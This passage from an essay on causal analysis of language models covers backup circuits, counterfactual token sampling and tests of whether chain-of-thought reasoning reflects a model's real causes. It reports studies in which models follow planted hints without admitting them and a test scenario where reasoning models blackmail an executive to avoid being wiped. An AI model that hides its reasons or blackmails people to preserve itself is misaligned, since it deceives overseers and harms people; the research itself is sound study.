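Under the 2015 definition, *A* is again an actual cause of the right answer. This is defensible because everything else added only 0.4 in the actual run. But no other component replaced *A* when we removed it. The answer becomes wrong only because the neuron, held fixed, keeps subtracting to offset a contribution that *A* no longer makes. The corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found suggest that this could happen often in newer models. Researchers who hold components fixed should therefore say which ones, and whether those components were inactive or were cancelling something.

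The right test also depends on what we want to know. Someone who plans to delete a head needs to know its total effect, with the backups free to respond. To find out which heads produced a particular answer, we need to hold the backups' outputs at their actual values.

### The prompts an explanation covers

Wang and colleagues found their circuit on prompts made from 15 templates. By their account, it finds the names, drops any that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. To test this account, they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the original prompts. When the added sentence instead mentioned John, whose name already appeared twice, the figure was 0.4 per cent.

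The account correctly suggested where the model would have trouble. But the model still preferred Mary about three times in four, even though it would have had no name left to give if it only dropped repeated names. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the model handles these prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the same circuit on further variants, and notes that few earlier studies had tested a circuit on prompts unlike those used to find it.

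We can express this limit with the set *K* from Halpern's definition of explanation. In our first example, *A*'s contribution of 3 guarantees the right answer, so it can explain the answer relative to prompts where nothing lowers the score. Suppose *K* also contains prompts on which another head subtracts 1.5. *A*'s contribution then leaves a score of only 1.5 on those prompts, so it no longer guarantees the right answer across *K*, although it may still have caused the answer to the original prompt.

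Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers who want such claims to hold beyond the cases they tested should state the causal assumptions behind them. They should specify the quantity they are trying to measure, the kinds of intervention involved, and which other explanations would fit the same results. For the name movers, the quantity could be the average change in the right name's lead, and the intervention could be replacing three heads' outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. Until someone removed the name movers, the results would fit equally well whether another head was a silent backup or useless.

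The main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If changing the activity in one layer changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can say that the layer affects refusal for the prompts and changes tested. The result doesn't show that the layer is the only mechanism for refusal, or that the same change would work against a new way of tricking the model.

Claims about a head's importance also depend on the comparison prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing and restoring heads gave similar rankings in GPT-2 small when the comparison prompt only swapped the two names, with a correlation of 0.92. When it used three new names, the correlation fell to 0.51. Interactions tend to be small when the two prompts produce similar activations, so a study that uses only such pairs may not show that a head's importance depends on the rest of the model.

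The result also depends on how we divide the network into components. If we treat *A* and *B* as a single component, removing it leaves a score of 0, so it is a but-for cause and we don't need to hold anything fixed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a network need not have one correct division into parts, and that the best choice depends on what a researcher wants to explain or control. Combining *A* and *B* is better for predicting what it would take to remove the behaviour, but we then can't distinguish *A*, which produced this answer, from *B*, which did nothing.

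## A hint in the prompt: sampled answers and the reasons a model gives

Suppose someone asks a language model a multiple-choice question and adds that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model writes several paragraphs of reasoning without mentioning the professor, then answers B. We may want to know whether the hint caused this answer, and whether the written reasoning did. Researchers call such reasoning a *chain of thought*, and developers train *reasoning models* to write one before they answer.

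Anyone who can edit the prompt and the reasoning can investigate both questions, even without the model's weights. The mail filter always treated the same email the same way, but a language model usually generates its words partly at random, so it may answer B on one run and C on the next with the same prompt.

### Running the model again without the hint

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program called a *sampler* picks one. The *temperature* setting controls how much chance is involved. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the most likely token, so the but-for test is easy. We delete the hint, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. At higher temperatures, a changed answer may be due to chance.

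Consider a model that answers with a single token and writes no reasoning:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of each answer with the hint | 8% | 62% | 30% |
| Chance of each answer without the hint | 70% | 20% | 10% |

On one run with the hint, the model answers B. To find out what it would have answered without the hint, we could *draw afresh* by running the model on the prompt without the hint. The chance of B is then 20 per cent, whatever happened on the original run. Or we could *replay* the original run with the same random numbers, changing only the hint.

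To replay a run, we need an equation for the sampler. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use the *Gumbel-max* method. For each token *t*, the sampler draws a random number *u*ₜ from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to study extreme values. It then picks the token with the highest value of

log *p*ₜ + *u*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the token's probability. Over many runs, this picks each token exactly as often as its probability requires. Once we know the random numbers, there is no chance left in the calculation. Here is one draw:

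| | Random number | Score with the hint | Score without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −2.33 | **−0.16** |
| B | 0.5 | **0.02** | −1.11 |
| C | −0.3 | −1.50 | −2.60 |

B has the highest score with the hint and A has the highest without it, so the hint was a but-for cause of B on this run. If B's random number had been 2.0 instead, B would have scored 1.52 with the hint and 0.39 without it. B would have won both times, so the hint would not have changed the answer.

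Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step. If we change a word partway through an answer and restart from the original seed, the generator begins at the wrong place in its sequence. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) independently proposed the same kind of model in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They work backwards from a finished text to random numbers that could have produced it.

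### How often the hint was necessary

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the chance that an effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur:

PN = *P*(*Y* would have been 0 if *X* had been 0 | *X* = 1, *Y* = 1)

Suppose we run the model 2,000 times and include the hint in 1,000 runs chosen at random. The model answers B in 620 of the runs with the hint and 200 of the runs without it. If we had left the hint out of the first group, about 200 of those runs would have given B. Even if all 200 are among the 620 that actually gave B, the other 420 would have given a different answer. The hint was therefore necessary for the answer in at least about 68 per cent of those 620 runs (420/620).

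If *p* is the rate with the hint, *q* is the rate without it and *p* is at least as large as *q*, the general rule is

(*p* − *q*)/*p* ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*)/*p*

In our example, the probability of necessity lies between 0.68 and 1. We can't narrow this range using the two rates alone, because we never see the same run both with and without the hint. Suppose the hint never turns the model away from B, an assumption Tian and Pearl call *monotonicity*. Then the 200 runs that would have given B without the hint are all among the 620 that gave B with it, and the probability is exactly 420/620. But a model might treat the hint as unreliable and reject an answer it would otherwise have given. In the extreme case, all 200 are among the 380 runs that did not give B with the hint, and the hint was necessary in all 620.

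The figure depends on the sampler as well as on the probability of each answer. Another common sampler lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws one random number, and picks the answer whose stretch contains it. B's stretch runs from 0.08 to 0.70 with the hint and from 0.70 to 0.90 without it. No number is in both stretches, so if we replay runs with this sampler, the hint was necessary every time. With the Gumbel sampler, any draw that gives B without the hint also gives B with it, because the hint multiplies B's probability by more than it multiplies A's or C's.

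| How we decide what would have happened | Share of B answers for which the hint was necessary |
|---|---|
| Replay with the Gumbel sampler | 68% |
| Draw afresh | 80% |
| Replay with the sampler that uses a line | 100% |

The range is even wider when the two rates are close. If the model gave B in 62 per cent of runs with the hint and 58 per cent without it, the hint could have been necessary for anywhere from 6 to 68 per cent of the B answers in the hinted runs.

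The lower limit also depends on random assignment. Suppose we use ordinary conversations instead, and people mostly add hints to easy questions whose answers they know. The model would then agree with the hint more often than it gives the same answers in conversations without hints, even if it ignored every hint. Courts face the same problem in cases about harmful substances, where they have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease. Tian and Pearl show that the exposure was then more likely than not to have been necessary for the disease, but only if nothing else explains why exposed people had a higher risk.

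### Is there a fact about what this run would have said?

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we should normally sample afresh when we change the prompt. Halpern and Pearl's equations determine a single value for each variable. In a *nondeterministic causal model*, the variables that a token depends on may determine only its probabilities. A run then shows only what happened given the values those variables actually had. Every token in a language model depends on all the text before it, so changing the prompt changes the input to every later token. The original run is therefore no evidence of what would have followed the new prompt. We can use only the model's ordinary probabilities for that prompt, which anyone can estimate by running the model on it many times.

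Beckers objects that replaying makes counterfactuals depend on irrelevant details. A computer's random numbers come from a formula, which may start from the current time. Replaying, taken literally, could then give a different answer about what a model would have said to another prompt if we also suppose that it was Wednesday instead of Tuesday. The Gumbel method avoids this by replacing the model's sampler, but Beckers doubts that we can then claim to describe the same model.

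The Gumbel method also favours the answer that actually occurred. It has a property called *counterfactual stability*, which means the answer can change only to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the original answer's. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replaying therefore always makes the observed token more likely than it would otherwise be. In our example, a run that gave B would have had a 32 per cent chance of giving B without the hint, instead of 20 per cent. Beckers gives the extreme case of a model that picks one of 1,000 numbers with equal probability, whatever the prompt. Under counterfactual stability it must pick the same number again, while a fresh draw has only a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. Beckers considers this bias useful for some purposes but unhelpful for explanations, because explaining an output involves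 finding changes that would have led to a different one.

Ravfogel and colleagues follow Pearl in distinguishing counterfactuals, which concern one occasion, from interventions, which show only how a changed system behaves in general. In their view, sampling another answer gives a new observation, unrelated to the run we asked about.

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a golden island and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue. With new random numbers, the story soon diverged from the original. When they replayed the original numbers, it stayed the same for a while, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. The random numbers were the same, so the new name must have changed the ending. In a larger test with 4,000 edited outputs, replayed text was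 also closer to the original than freshly drawn text was, though the method is designed to produce that similarity.

Halpern's definition of a cause keeps the context fixed, and the random draw is part of the context. This supports replaying a run if someone has recorded the sampler that produced it. If we replay the run with a different sampler, we learn about that sampler instead, and the answer in our example can be anywhere from 68 to 100 per cent. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other samplers are possible, and defend their choice partly because psychologists have long used the same kind of model for human choices.

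Usually nobody has recorded the sampler's random draws, and we can say only that without the hint the chance of B would have been 20 per cent instead of 62. That is enough to make the hint a cause by Lewis's standard for causes that only raise the chance of an effect. We can also avoid the problem by removing chance. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, generates its texts without random sampling for this reason, and mentions averaging over many texts as an alternative.

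### Hints that models use but do not mention

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 could follow a hint without mentioning it. They gave each model example questions with the options ordered so that the right answer was always (A). The models then often chose (A) for a new question. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models' reasoning never mentioned the order of the options and argued in detail for (A) even when (A) was wrong.

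Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and extends the experiment to 12 models with public weights. Young used 300 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influencing a model if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint.

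The five hints that added text to the prompt did this 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs. The sixth only rearranged the options, and it rarely worked. Young had two methods of judging whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
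| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods differ most for the hint about a professor's belief. The keyword search accepted any mention of that belief, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to determine whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model might mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. We need to know which method each study used before we compare their figures.

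The rates, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

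A rough keyword search found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning and never in its answers.

Young ran each prompt once, at temperature 0. For a deterministic model, comparing the answers with and without the hint is the but-for test. But Beckers notes that temperature 0 makes models only approximately deterministic, so a few answers may have changed by chance. A second run without the hint would have shown how often that happens. The experiment also leaves out questions for which the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. A hint can contribute to those answers too, just as a match contributes to a fire that lightning would have started without it.

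In all these studies, researchers plant a hint so that they know one of the causes in advance. Unreliable reasoning also occurs without hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. A model might answer yes to both and give reasoning for each. The reasons can't both be sound, but without a planted hint it is harder to tell what caused the answers.

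### Reasoning that carries a hint without naming it

Reasoning that omits the hint leaves out a cause of the answer, but the reasoning may still be a cause itself. The hint may lead the model to recall facts that favour B, and those facts may then lead it to answer B. To find out, we can separate the hint from the reasoning that it produced. Suppose we paste each kind of reasoning into each kind of prompt and find the following chances of B:

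| | Reasoning written with the hint | Reasoning written without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the hint | 62% | 40% |
| Prompt without the hint | 50% | 20% |

Adding the hint while keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it raises the chance of B by 20 percentage points. This is the hint's *direct effect*. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the chance by 30 points, which is the *indirect effect*. The two add up to 50 points, but the hint's total effect is only 42, because sometimes either the hint or the reasoning alone is enough to change the answer to B.

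*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimates the direct and indirect effects of a hint when the reasoning does not mention it, and finds that part of the hint's influence often still passes through the reasoning. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in data attached to the question, and the indirect effect when the hint was made of black squares. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a model changes its answer to match a hint while its reasoning stays nearly the same, so almost all of the hint's effect must have been direct.

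In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how the indirect effect builds up. They ran a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 100 times on each MMLU question, with and without a professor's hint. They kept 40 questions for which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They put its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

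The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The model also wrote "Wait", which often signals second thoughts, 30 per cent less often when it had a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the model does reason its way to the answer, but the hint biases many small choices on the way. A reader may therefore find no false sentence in the reasoning.

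These results cover only questions on which the hint worked and reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They also correspond to the bottom row of our table, where the hint is removed. Because the hint was in the original prompt, the 2015 definition allows us to test the reasoning only with the hint present, as in the top row, while the earlier definitions allow both tests. If the hint alone were enough to make the model answer B, changing the reasoning would make no difference in the top row but could still make a large difference in the bottom row.

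A written step can be a cause of a model's answer and still give a false impression of how the model found it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a trigonometry problem given with a hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had worked backwards from the hint to choose 0.8.

Macar and colleagues found something similar in hiring decisions by another model, Qwen3-8B. They gave it the same CVs under different names and compared its decisions about Black women with those about white men. Models almost never mention race or sex as a reason in such tests. But the candidate's apparent race and sex affected which other points the model raised, such as whether the candidate was overqualified. On average, whether the model raised these points accounted for 77.5 per cent of the difference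 in decisions. This figure comes from correlations, so it is weaker evidence than moving the reasoning from one prompt to another.

### Cutting and rewriting the reasoning

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. The answers changed much more on some tasks than on others.

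In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of measuring how important a single sentence is in a model's reasoning. They used 10 difficult mathematics problems that the same 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. The reasoning averaged 144 sentences.

For one measure, the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. Its answers changed most after sentences that carried out calculations. For the second measure, they let the model continue to the end, 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times from the point just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. By this measure, the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step.

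The results differ because each measure lets different parts of the model's output change. If we remove a calculation and let the model continue, it may do the same calculation in the next sentence, because its plan still requires it. If we remove the plan, the rest of the solution may change. If we instead make the model answer at once, the early steps can seem to have contributed nothing. This happens when the solution needs a fact that the model always recalls near the end, because every answer forced before then will be poor.

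Macar and colleagues also examined how the source of the replacement text affects the result. Researchers had often inserted sentences they wrote themselves or took from another model. When Macar and colleagues did this in a fictional scenario, it had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. They then had the model produce many possible next sentences and chose one with the meaning they wanted. Sentences chosen this way had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely. A model may ignore or quickly overrule a sentence it would never have written, so a handwritten change that has no effect is weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

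In the scenario, an AI assistant learns from emails that its company will wipe it that afternoon, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed him, and sometimes wrote that their survival came first. Removing these statements about survival hardly changed the chance of blackmail, while sentences in which the model planned what to do had much more influence.

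This is good evidence that writing about survival did not lead to the blackmail. It doesn't show that the models had no tendency to preserve themselves. The emails still announced that the company would wipe the assistant, which may have affected the plan whether or not the model wrote about it. Macar and colleagues accept that their tests can't reveal motives the text does not express.

### When the model would have reached the answer anyway

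Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly. The table shows what Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT did with the errors:

| Questions | Accuracy without the error | Ignored the error and answered correctly | Corrected the error in writing | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
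|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable, because a language model sorted the continuations and its division between ignoring and correcting an error depended heavily on its instructions. Of the continuations that avoided the error, it classed 4 per cent as having ignored it under one set of instructions and 89 per cent under another. The type of error does not explain the trend, since changed numbers misled the model being tested in 64.5 per cent of cases on a hard arithmetic task but only 3.9 per cent in school mathematics.

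If changing a step leads to a wrong answer, the original step was a but-for cause of the right one, unless the difference was due to chance. If the model still answers correctly, it may have originally relied on its written sum but been able to redo the sum when it found the error. So a correct answer doesn't support Jia and Mu's inference that the written reasoning did not causally determine the answer, or that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy questions. Redoing the work is easier in school mathematics than on harder tasks, so the trend in the table may show how often the model could recover from an error, not how often it used what it had written.

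Other tests share this problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes steps from a model's reasoning to count how many were necessary for the answer. It found that 37 per cent were necessary for MiniMax's model, compared with 91 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 on school mathematics. The paper concedes that a model with several sound routes to an answer would look as if its reasoning were only for show. It suggests that MiniMax's figure is consistent with about three routes, but the figure is also consistent with a model that ignores most of its steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning, given the question. If the model can also answer straight from the question, that measure can be low even when the model used the reasoning.

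To settle the matter, we have to change the reasoning while holding the backup fixed, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. Whether we can do that depends on where the backup is. If the model would write the missing step again later, we can keep it out of the later text. Macar and colleagues do this by resampling whenever the removed idea comes back, until they get a continuation without it. In the blackmail scenario, this showed that the planning sentences were important, although they had seemed no more influential than the others when the model was free to repeat them. If the original reasoning makes the same point twice, we have to remove both sentences.

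A backup that never appears in the text is much harder to hold fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that models sometimes write a wrong step and correct it before they answer, without writing the correction down. Editing the text can't prevent this. Someone with access to the weights could freeze the components that make the correction, but would have to find them first. Bogdan and colleagues block attention to a chosen sentence so that later text can't draw on it directly. This removes the sentence's direct influence but does not hold any backup fixed.

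The silent calculation may also have taken place on the original run, alongside the written reasoning. If each was enough to produce the answer, changing the reasoning while holding the calculation fixed would hide the reasoning's influence. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes evidence that some of the calculation happens before the reasoning is written. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple programs to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, these predictions were as good as those of a language model that read all of it. This doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect on the answer, because the activity might only predict what the reasoning will do. When Jia and Mu changed the internal activity that best predicted how Gemma would respond to an error, its response mostly stayed the same.

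The problem is smaller for questions that a model almost never gets right when it has to answer at once, because it probably can't work out the answers without writing down its reasoning. If it still answers such a question correctly after we change a step in that reasoning, either the step was unnecessary or the model corrected it in the text that followed, where we can look for the correction.
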